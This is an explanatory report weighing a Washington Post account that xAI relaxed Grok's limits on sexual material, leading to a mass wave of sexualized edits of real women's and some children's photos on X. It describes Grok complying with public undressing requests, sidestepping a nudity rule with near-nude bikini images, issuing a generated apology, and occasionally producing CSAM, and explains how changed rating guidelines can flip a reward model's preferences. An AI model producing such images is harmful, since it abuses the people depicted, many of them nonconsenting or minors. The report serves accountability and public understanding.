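# The Washington Post report that Musk loosened Grok's safeguards, and the sexual images that followed

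## Grok, xAI and X before the scandal

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. It answers questions in text, and since August 2024 it has also made pictures. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter) began asking it to alter photos of women, and in some cases of children, so that they appeared in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that it made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

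In early February 2026 the Washington Post attributed the scandal to Musk's push to make Grok more popular, which it said had led xAI to relax its limits on sexual material. News coverage often blurred the differences between the products named Grok and between kinds of image, but testing the Post's account depends on those differences.

Musk had always sold Grok as less restrained than its rivals. Newcombe reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Musk worried in 2023 that OpenAI's ChatGPT was learning to be politically correct, and that xAI boasted Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". This early marketing was about jokes, politics and forbidden topics in text. It shows that xAI wanted Grok to refuse fewer requests, but it is not evidence that anyone there planned for sexual pictures of real people.

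### The company and its names

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, about five months after he bought Twitter, and controlled the two as separate companies for two years. xAI bought X's parent company on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) also covered the second purchase.

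The first purchase matters more for the images because, from the end of March 2025, one company both built Grok and owned the network where Grok published its pictures. SpaceX now reports Grok, X and its AI computing business as a single "AI segment".

The company was still called xAI when the scandal broke, and that remains the least confusing name for it. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

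### The Grok account, the app and the website

"Grok" can mean a model, which is the trained software that produces text or pictures, or any of several interfaces through which people use it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, uses the Grok case to show why the difference matters.

Grok's most visible interface is its account on X. In 2025 X began letting users tag the account in a post and get a public answer, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. A user can therefore tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask for a change. The altered picture appears in the same thread, where the stranger and everyone else reading it can see it.

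The Grok app and website are a separate service, where users can talk to Grok or make images, including with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. The results stay private unless the user shares them. The two services have had different limits. Ding and colleagues note that when X restricted image-making by the Grok account to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still make images through the app and website. A statement that "Grok" no longer does something may therefore be true of only one service. Outsiders can collect and count the account's public replies, but they see private images only when a user shares them or a link leaks.

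### Generating an image and editing a photo

Grok's first image tool generated pictures only from text descriptions, using Flux, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. Flux is a diffusion model, which starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. Such a system can draw a recognizable politician or film star because its training data included many pictures of that person, but it generally can't produce a likeness of a private person.

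In December 2024 xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes a network trained on billions of examples from the internet to predict the next piece of a sequence that mixes text and images. Because the model accepts images as input, a user can supply a photo with written instructions and receive a changed version. The Decoder (2024) noted that this design allowed direct editing and that X planned to let users edit uploaded images. That feature arrived in March 2025.

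Photo editing put more people at risk. The photo supplies the face, the body and often the room, so the model does not need to have been trained on images of the person, and anyone who has posted a picture of themselves can become a target.

### Terms for the images and the limits on them

Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop harmful output. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and give it standing written instructions. It can also filter requests before the model acts on them and pictures before the user sees them. Staff can review what gets through. A product may have only some of these safeguards.

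A sexualized image shows a person in a sexual pose or in revealing clothing, or presents them sexually in some other way. The category is wider than nudity, and its definition varies slightly between studies that count such images. Undressing, or nudification, means using AI to alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear nude or barely clothed.

A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person, genuine or generated, made or shared without their consent. Ding and colleagues also count threats to make or share one. They avoid the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because activists object that "pornography" implies consent. For the same reason, specialists now call sexual imagery of minors child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many legal systems ban CSAM even when it is AI-generated.

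Suppose a stranger uses an AI tool to edit a holiday photo of a fully dressed woman so that she appears in a very small bikini. This is undressing, and the result is a sexualized image. Many people would also call it a nonconsensual intimate image, but a law that requires nudity would not cover it, and a filter that detects only nudity would miss it. If the woman had requested the edit herself, the image would be just as sexualized but consensual. A nude image of an invented adult is also sexualized, but it involves no real person and no undressing. If the photo showed a child, the edit could be CSAM, depending on the image and the country's law, and consent would be irrelevant because a child cannot give it.

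A January 2026 Washington Post article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, found that Grok would not show people naked but repeatedly followed requests to put them in clothing that covered almost nothing. A rule against nudity can therefore work as written while Grok still produces many sexualized images, typically of people in bikinis.

### Undressing apps before Grok

Fake sexual images made with software predate Grok. In December 2017, Reddit users made nude pictures of famous women with software that swaps one face for another. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many members moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepFakes. That site grew to more than 650,000 users, according to figures collected by Ding and colleagues. It closed in early May 2025 after a service provider dropped it, within days of the first press reports about Grok's sexual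 images.

Face-swapping took skill, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how later tools required less. Hobbyists learned to adapt free image models to a particular person with as few as 20 photographs. Commercial undressing sites then reduced the work to uploading one picture and clicking. DeepNude, an early undressing app, had over 95,000 active users in 2019. It could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

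The business grew quickly. Ding and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which found that 34 undressing services drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The publication Indicator later estimated that the business was worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 such sites. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. Together these had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, so they don't measure the amount of abuse.

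The targets have probably changed as well. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan between late January and early March 2026. About 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier research. Part of that gap comes from where the researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets and 4chan has no such rule. Still, the 4chan figures show plenty of demand for pictures of people the requesters know personally.

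The technology site 404 Media called the events on X an escalation of old behavior. They were an escalation partly because Grok was more convenient than undressing apps, whose customers had to find the service, often pay for it, and then post the picture elsewhere. The Grok account made the picture and published it in one step, beneath the victim's own post on a major social network.

### Why other AI companies limited images of real people

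By 2024 the best-known image generators had rules against much of this. OpenAI's DALL-E barred pictures of politicians, which lowered the company's legal exposure and hindered disinformation, according to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*. Disinformation was a pressing worry when Grok's image tool appeared. Fortune (2024) warned of mass deepfakes, meaning convincing fake images of real people, three months before a US presidential election. A company can also rarely check whether the person in a photo has agreed to an edit, so refusing whole classes of request is simpler and safer than judging each one.

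xAI treated such refusals as a weakness in its competitors. When it launched Aurora it advertised realistic portraits of famous people. The Decoder reproduced a collage from xAI in which DALL-E and Google's Imagen declined to draw Musk while other generators obliged.

Grok's safeguards differed from its competitors' in degree. Grok had some limits from the start. Fortune's reporter ran into several in August 2024, and GZERO Media mentioned a reported ban on nudity, though xAI had not published its detailed rules. Competitors' safeguards could also be bypassed. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis.

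### From the first image tool to the December wave

- **August 13, 2024:** xAI announces Grok-2, in a text that Notebookcheck reproduced, and adds image generation with Flux.
- **Early December 2024:** X makes Grok free to use, within limits. Aurora appears for some users and vanishes again over a weekend, as Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* recounts.
- **December 9, 2024:** xAI officially releases Aurora on X.
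- **March 2025:** xAI lets users upload a photo and have Grok edit it.
- **March 28, 2025:** xAI buys X.
- **May 4, 2025:** Grok undresses a woman in a travel photo that she had posted the day before, one of the early African cases that the fact-checking site Dubawa documented.
- **May 6, 2025:** Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, brings the practice to wide notice.
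- **May 2025:** The Take It Down Act, a US federal law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images, real or AI-made, receives the president's signature.
- **July 2025:** xAI adds "companions", animated characters for conversation; a "spicy" mode for Grok Imagine follows.
- **Late December 2025:** With a new editing feature on X, requests to undress people in photos swell into a mass trend.

A smaller version of the December episode took place in May. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed users replying to women's photos with requests that Grok undress them. Newcombe reported that Grok refused full nudity but posted versions showing the women in lingerie or bikinis, or sometimes a link to a separate chat that held the picture. Dozens of users were making such requests, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya.

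When a South African activist asked Grok to explain itself, its reply included an admission of a "gap in our safeguards" and a promise of a policy review. Some coverage quoted the reply, but a chatbot's generated apology doesn't show what xAI's staff knew or intended. X had not answered 404 Media's questions when the story ran.

After the report, Grok began to refuse such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So by May 2025 the problem was public, and Grok could refuse at least the plainest forms of the request. Seven months later it was granting large numbers of them. In the first week of January, Fortune (2026) reported only that Grok had "apparently" begun to approve a large number of edits to other people's photos, and xAI answered the magazine's questions with an automated message.

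## What the Washington Post reported and on what evidence

The Washington Post published its report on Monday, February 2, 2026, the day SpaceX bought xAI. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the full text republished by the Australian site The Nightly, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin argue that Musk's campaign to make Grok more popular led xAI to embrace sexual material, and that this change resulted in the wave of images. Two follow-up stories confirm the date. Dodds's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, in The Independent, refers to the Post's story "on Monday", and Orain's *Elon Musk promoted explicit content with Grok's AA* (2026), from the Spanish agency Europa Press, appeared the next day.

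### From popularity to the wave of images

The Post reported that Grok sat dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and described this as a sore spot for Musk. After he left his government role in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there, and pushed to make Grok more popular. In meetings he championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

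The Washington Post presents changes in xAI's training work and products as part of this push. The company had asked its human data team, whose "AI tutors" label Grok's outputs to improve them, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and disturbing content. By summer it had changed its advice that workers skip sexual material, and it released Ani, an anime-style companion given sexual instructions.

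Safety staff at X warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Then, in December, xAI merged its editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that this let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale.

The dates don't fully fit this sequence. Staff received the waiver weeks before Musk left government, and the first publicized cases of undressing also date from early May. The article is also inconsistent about when he returned. According to one passage, he has been at the offices constantly since leaving government in May, but another describes him as a visible presence "in the early spring". Musk was xAI's chief executive throughout and may have been pressing for growth before he came back, but the article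 offers no evidence that he asked for the waiver.

### Who the sources are and what they support

The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained documents. Some of these people spoke anonymously for fear of professional retribution, and the article names none of the former employees. It names three interviewees, none identified as an xAI insider: Thiel; David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who once worked on responsible AI at Meta; and Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and who became a target of the images.

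| Claim | Evidence the Post gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| xAI gave the human data team a waiver in spring 2025 | A copy of the waiver and two former employees | Why xAI wanted workers to handle the material |
| Musk championed user active seconds | Two people | Whether the measure affected any decision about images |
| xAI instructed its companions to hold users' attention, in Ani's case partly through sex | Source code from Grok.com, which the Post verified | Who wrote or approved the instructions |
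| xAI first advised several teams to skip sexual material | Three people | Whether a written rule existed |
| The advice had changed by summer 2025 | Two people | Who changed it, and why |
| Grok complied with about 90 percent of undressing requests | One person's estimate | How many requests the person saw, and when |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 | Two people | How many other staff worked on image safety |
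| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management | Two people | Which managers heard the warnings, and what they answered |
| X's filters could not cope with AI-made nudity | One person | How much the filters missed |

The Post also reported that, soon after Musk's return, the human data team received a human resources note with instructions to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. The article does not explain how the reporters learned of the note.

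Anonymous testimony is most useful when the witness had direct knowledge of a simple fact. Someone who labeled images for xAI knows what instructions they received, and a member of a small safety team knows how many people were on it. The reporters know who these people are and can check that they held the jobs they describe. Readers can't do this or tell whether a source bears a grudge, whether the "two people" behind one claim are the same two behind the next, or whether one of them heard it from the other. Such testimony is also weak evidence of motive, because a worker can know that a rule changed without knowing who changed it or why.

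The 90 percent estimate has little value as a measured rate. It comes from one person who worked with Grok's image generator and often saw undressing requests from the spring of 2025 onward. Workers see only the requests the company sends them, which may differ greatly from those users make overall. The estimate also fits poorly with reports that Grok began refusing the most obvious of these requests after the press coverage in May, unless the person was describing an earlier period or a different service. If the account is accurate, though, xAI workers were seeing undressing requests months before December.

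Gold's January CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, also supports the claim about warnings. It cited a source who said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk. CNN and the Post may have spoken to the same people, so this may not be independent confirmation.

In June, a named witness came forward when Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. The warnings mentioned in eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* were about discrimination and information on weapons of mass destruction. His claims had not been tested in court when eWeek wrote. They make it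 easier to believe that xAI dismissed safety complaints, but they don't bear directly on the images.

### Whether xAI acted "deliberately"

The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog said in *Elon Musk’s Bet on Adult Content Boosts Grok’s Competitiveness* that xAI had "deliberately allowed" sexualized content to make Grok popular. Siddiqui and colleagues use "deliberately" only once, about Ani, and support it with source code. The code shows that sexual conversation was intended, because it contains instructions for Ani to be possessive and sexual. It also contains instructions for other companions to keep a stalling conversation going.

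The waiver is weaker evidence of intent. It shows that xAI expected its workers to encounter sexual material, but teaching a model to refuse such material also requires people to look at it. The Post's less innocent reading depends on employees' statements that the advice to skip sexual material changed and that a team working on Grok's audio abilities regularly trained it on explicit conversations.

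The evidence is thinner still for pictures of real people. One employee recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nude images, but that does not amount to permission to undress strangers. The Post writes that xAI was "rolling back guardrails on sexual material", but it identifies no image filter that the company removed and cites no order from Musk to loosen one. Nothing in the article shows that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to undress people without their consent.

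The closest thing to an instruction from Musk comes from St. Clair, who told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", internet slang for defiantly outspoken. That request is about Grok's general manner. St. Clair was in a custody dispute with Musk and, as Dodds notes, had sued xAI over images of herself, but she may still be right about how closely he follows the product.

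CNN had already published a more specific account from one of Gold's sources, who said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. Staff may well treat an owner's displeasure as an order. But this is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't establish which restrictions Musk disliked or whether anyone then relaxed them.

Later in February, former employees spoke to The Verge. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one as saying that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equates safety with censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* describes this as a deliberate push for a less restricted model. The claim is a former employee's opinion of Musk's motives, and neither summary mentions an instruction about images.

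In the same Verge article, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, another former employee attributed Grok's turn to sexual content partly to the loss of the safety team, which had left little review of new models. On this account, many of the images got through because hardly anyone remained to stop them, which doesn't require xAI to have planned them. The earlier explanation can also be true, since a company that regards safety work as censorship is likely to employ few people to do it.

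Musk's public posts are a separate kind of evidence because they don't depend on an anonymous witness. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March against X, xAI and SpaceX, argues that he endorsed the editing feature when he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31 and commented "Perfect". But the posts came after the trend had begun, and they don't explain why the safeguards were weak when the feature launched.

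Grok's later success does not settle what xAI intended either. The Post cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December. The reporters take this as a sign that Musk's push had worked in at least one way, but they also say the controversy brought Grok to wider notice, and a scandal can attract users without anyone having planned it. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, June 2026) relayed a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That makes a commercial motive for permitting sexual content more plausible, but it is weak evidence of xAI's intentions a year earlier.

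### What Musk and his companies answered

Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment from the Post, and X did not respond to a separate one. The Post instead cited Musk's statements from January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that the company fixes the bug immediately when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected. When CNN asked xAI about the images that month, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". A company that replies to reporters this way may stay silent whether a story is right or wrong, so its silence is very weak evidence for or against the Post's report.

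xAI's later statements were about safety in general or the conduct of users. In mid-February Musk replied to the former employees who had spoken to The Verge that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. In July xAI sued a user whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok, according to Maruf's CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

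The company, by then called SpaceXSI, gave its fullest reply in November, after Virginia and Oregon sued. It told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its image and video tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The statement gives a rival account of the scandal, in which users got around the safeguards and the company repaired them. That may be true of some cases, but it doesn't fit the January wave well, because many users got their pictures by asking for them plainly and in public. None of these replies addresses the waiver, the labeling rules, user active seconds or the warnings from X's safety teams.

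### How other outlets retold the report

Weatherbed's (2026) short item in The Verge stayed close to the Post's text. The item's headline was about the safety teams' repeated warnings, and it quoted the Post's passage on why X's filters missed newly made images.

Other outlets turned the Post's claim about pressure and its consequences into a claim about a plan. In *Media report*, published by the German technology site heise, Knobloch wrote that the deepfakes were "possibly calculated" and may have been created intentionally to make X more interesting. The hedges are fair, but the Post's reporters wrote mainly about Grok's popularity and never suggested that xAI had planned the deepfakes. Orain's article dropped the hedges and described Musk as personally promoting explicit content. It also presented two organizations' separate estimates of the number of images as a single count.

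Dodds went further, writing that Musk "reportedly told engineers to lean into sexual features", including explicit images. The Post reports no such instruction. Dodds also wrote that xAI's "entire safety team" was two or three people. The Post gives that number for the AI safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, and says a small group of senior leaders held other safety responsibilities. Even counting those leaders, xAI's safety staffing looks thin.

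Some of these claims have since reached the courts. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon suits "draw heavily" on investigative reporting by news outlets, so a claim in both a newspaper and a complaint may come from the same few witnesses. New Mexico's 83-page suit, covered on December 1 in Willis's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026), also alleges repeated warnings. The state says they came from employees, testers and users, but its press release gives no dates for them, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out. It is therefore unclear whether xAI had those warnings before it opened the editing tool to everyone on X.

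## How xAI's training work came to include sexual material

Part of the Post's case concerns xAI's human data team: the waiver, the note about job candidates and the changed advice on sexual material. The team's work could affect the public only if it changed which requests Grok would fulfill. Human ratings can change that, as a small calculation shows.

### How human ratings change a model

A language model first learns by predicting text across a huge collection of examples. It can then continue almost any kind of writing, including a polite refusal or a pornographic story. Developers narrow its behavior in a second stage, called post-training, with help from people such as xAI's AI tutors.

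In the simplest method, a tutor writes or approves a good response to a request, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Good demonstrations like these take time to write, so developers also collect comparisons. The model produces two outputs for the same request, and a tutor who has read the company's guidelines marks the better one.

The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. The usual formula connecting scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

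P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, the chance that a tutor prefers A is 50 percent, and it rises toward 100 percent as r(A) increases relative to r(B).

Suppose a user asks for a photo of a woman to be altered so that she appears undressed. Output A is a refusal and output B is the altered picture. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that tutors will prefer the refusal 82 percent of the time.

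Now suppose the company rewrites its guidelines, and tutors start choosing the picture in three out of four such comparisons. Further training adjusts the scores until the predicted preference for the refusal falls to 25 percent, which happens when B exceeds A by about 1.1. The formula and the requests haven't changed, so the new guidelines alone have reversed which response the reward model scores higher.

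In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from the original model, so that it does not learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. The tutors do not need to see the exact request a user will later make, because the reward model also scores outputs for requests similar to those the tutors worked on.

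Image tools can learn from comparisons in the same way, but "labeling" an image can also mean writing a caption for it, which helps a generator learn what the words look like, or marking it as forbidden, which helps a filter learn what to block. A statement that xAI's workers labeled nude pictures therefore leaves open whether the labels were meant to help generate such images or block them.

### What xAI has disclosed about its own training

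xAI has not published its procedure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the technical summary that accompanied one of its models, covers post-training in a single sentence. It mentions training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals presumably include tutors' ratings, while synthetic ones come from software, often another AI model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for a later model, uses the same phrase. The calculation above therefore illustrates the standard method, and xAI's may differ.

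In its *xAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university center that grades AI developers on openness, scored xAI zero on disclosure of how it acquires its data. That category includes whether a developer pays people to create or annotate material.

The duties in xAI's job advertisement *AI Tutor* include labeling and annotating text, voice and video, and sometimes recording audio. Another xAI advertisement, *Image Tutor*, called for expertise in photography, digital art or design, and described work on Grok's ability to interpret and generate "compelling and tasteful visual content". So at least some image tutors were hired to improve the pictures Grok made, not just to catch bad ones.

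Sexual material can also enter a model through its training data, before tutors rate its outputs. X had long allowed pornography, and SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* lists images from X among the more than one billion images the company used. The company says it filtered the data for quality and safety. The summary describes a 2026 model, so it does not show what data the 2025 image tools were trained on.

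An August 2026 class action makes the much more serious claim that xAI trained Grok's undressing abilities on real images of child abuse. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that the complaint bases this partly on Grok's terms of service, which the complaint says treat everything posted on X as training material. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. These terms don't prove that a particular file passed filtering and was used in training. A model can also produce CSAM without training on such files, by combining what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult nudity.

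### The waiver and the new labeling rules

xAI gave the human data team the waiver weeks before Musk left government, so probably in April or May 2025. It warned of exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and said that this might traumatize workers or "cause you psychological stress". The Post describes the form as a request that they pledge to work with profane content. The words it quotes are more limited. They cover violence as well as sex, they concern what workers might encounter, and they don't mention what Grok was supposed to learn.

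xAI's website described a mission "to accelerate human scientific discovery", but some of the staff told Siddiqui and colleagues that the form made them wonder at the time whether the company would now produce anything that attracted users and kept them.

Over the next few months the work changed. A manager said that team members suddenly had to listen to a stream of sexual audio, including lewd conversations between people in Tesla cars and the cars' chatbot, and users' sexual exchanges with Grok's chatbots. According to the Post, the team encountered this material while training Grok to take part in such conversations. This is the article's clearest explanation of what the labeling was for, but it doesn't cover images.

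The audio recognition team used explicit recordings, some of which depicted sexual violence. These recordings are weaker evidence because speech-to-text software has to transcribe whatever people say. Accurate transcripts of obscene remarks train a model to recognize such remarks, and further training determines how it replies.

The human resources note that had recruiters ask candidates whether explicit material would bother them is similarly ambiguous, because a company would ask this whether it was hiring people to remove pornography or to improve it.

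According to the Post, xAI originally told workers to skip sexual material so that they would not teach the chatbot how to make it. Someone at the company evidently thought that ordinary labeling could have that effect. By summer 2025, one image worker said, xAI allowed workers to label AI-made nudes.

Dropping the old rule was not necessarily reckless, because even a company that wanted Grok to refuse more reliably would have had to do so eventually. If tutors skip every sexual request, the reward model gets no examples in which a refusal is rated above an obscene picture. It has to extrapolate from other subjects, where tutors generally prefer the output that does what the user asked. Whether the change was reckless depends on the instruction that replaced the rule, and the Post doesn't report one beyond the permission to label.

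The same worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of undressing requests, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the worker saw Grok's outputs before or after filtering. Tutors often see a model's outputs before filters block some of them. If this worker did, users would have received fewer of these pictures than the estimate suggests. The Post also doesn't say whether the estimate counted bikini pictures as compliance or only nude ones.

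Even so, the estimate is awkward for xAI, because if workers were seeing these requests as early as the spring, the company had the examples it needed to train Grok to refuse them. If tutors had consistently marked the altered pictures as wrong, and xAI had trained on those marks, Grok should have complied less often over time. The worker gave one figure for the whole period, so there is no way to tell whether it did.

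### What Business Insider's sources had described in September

Business Insider had reported many of these details more than four months before the Post's article, in *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (September 21, 2025). Few people outside xAI were then paying attention to how it trained Grok. Storyboard18, an Indian media-news site, reported in its summary, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), that Business Insider had interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of the workers said they had encountered sexually explicit material in their work, including users' requests for CSAM.

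This testimony is valuable because the workers spoke before the December wave, so they were not reinterpreting old assignments after a scandal about images. Some may still have had grievances. Tangermann notes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI laid off 500 workers the month they spoke, including people in charge of data annotation. Some of the workers who spoke may also have talked to the Post later.

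Staff told Business Insider that they had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files to refine the model. Storyboard18 also describes "Project Rabbit", in which workers transcribed users' chats to improve Grok's conversation. Many of the chats were sexual, and one worker compared the job to listening to "audio porn". Workers felt they were eavesdropping because users did not seem to realize that other people might hear them.

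xAI split the project in two. The branch that kept the name Rabbit handled adult themes, while "Fluffy" was supposed to teach Grok to talk with children. This division is better evidence of purpose than the recordings themselves. A company that only wanted Grok to turn down sexual conversation would have little need for a separate adult branch. A later summary, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025), says that xAI used the explicit material to train Grok's avatars.

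xAI's handling of child abuse material was different. Workers had instructions to flag it in an internal system, which would quarantine it and keep it out of future training data, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025). More recently they also had to tell their managers. Staff said that users had asked for pornographic pictures of children and for stories that put minors in sexual situations, and that Grok had on rare occasions produced such material.

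These accounts show xAI trying to keep CSAM out of Grok's training while it worked on adult sexual content. It is harder to say whether a developer can keep the two apart. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line ends up with "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Tangermann quotes Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse imagery, who said that a company whose model allows nudity has to take very strong measures to ensure that nothing involving children gets out.

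Under a ban on all sexual images, a tutor marks every one as wrong. Once the company allows some, the tutor has to judge whether the person shown looks adult and whether they are real. The model has to learn those distinctions from the tutors' answers, including their mistakes.

NCMEC's records, one outside check on xAI's vigilance, reflected poorly on the company at the time. The center received 67,000 reports involving generative AI for 2024, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from xAI. Grok could make images only from August of that year, which may explain part of the gap.

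The company later gave far larger numbers. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that it had submitted more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 already in 2026. He said xAI had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. He also disclosed that NCMEC complained in late 2025 that the reports lacked details that would help the police, and that xAI then resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. The totals show that xAI was reporting on a large scale by the end of 2025, but they can't show how well its training worked because they don't separate pictures that Grok made from files that users uploaded or requests that Grok refused.

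### Whether the aim was to refuse or to produce

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Users ask chatbots for sexual material whether or not the company wants them to, and the waiver may reflect that. Storyboard18 reports that xAI's workers signed such agreements for general labeling as well as for adult projects, since an explicit request could turn up in either. Companies commonly ask content moderators, the people who review posts for forbidden material, to sign similar warnings, and a company that hid the risk from its workers would deserve more criticism.

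xAI did also use sexual material to train refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, says the company trained the model on examples of appropriate responses to harmful requests. It also trained filters to reject certain classes of request, CSAM among them, using both artificial examples and data from real use. Somebody has to decide which of those real requests are harmful. An undated job advertisement, xAI's *Safety Tutor*, describes a role in labeling risky scenarios and compliance with company policy. Without a date, it can't show that anyone was doing that job in the summer of 2025.

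The waiver, the hiring question and the hours spent with explicit files fit either purpose. Other records inside xAI would separate them:

| Record | If xAI was teaching refusal | If xAI was teaching production | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for comparing outputs | Tutors prefer the refusal | Tutors prefer the more explicit or lifelike output | No guidelines for sexual requests |
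| Questions about each explicit image | Does it break a rule? | Is it realistic, attractive and true to the request? | Workers reviewed files "to refine the model" |
| Destination of the labeled files | Filters, refusal training or quarantine | Training data for the generator | Quarantine for CSAM; nothing on adult images |
| Tests before and after the change | Grok refuses more often | Grok complies more often or makes better images | One worker's estimate, with no trend |

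The last of these would probably be the easiest to produce. xAI already keeps an internal set of requests that violate its safety policy and has a separate model judge whether Grok assisted or refused. Running a similar set of undressing requests on successive versions of the image tool through 2025 would show whether training had made the tool more or less likely to comply.

The available evidence suggests that xAI was training Grok to produce sexual conversation with adults. The manager's account, the adult branch of Project Rabbit and the work on avatars all support this, and xAI later released a companion with instructions to be sexual. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, the catalog entry for customers who use the model through Microsoft's cloud service, also warns that the model may produce explicit content more readily than others. The entry says that post-training taught the model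 to refuse CSAM, among other things. xAI could therefore have been teaching Grok to engage with one kind of sexual material while rejecting another.

Images of invented adults probably fall in the permitted category. Musk said in January 2026 that Grok's adult setting in the United States would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", about what an R-rated film can show. Labeling nude pictures to make that feature work would be consistent with his stated policy.

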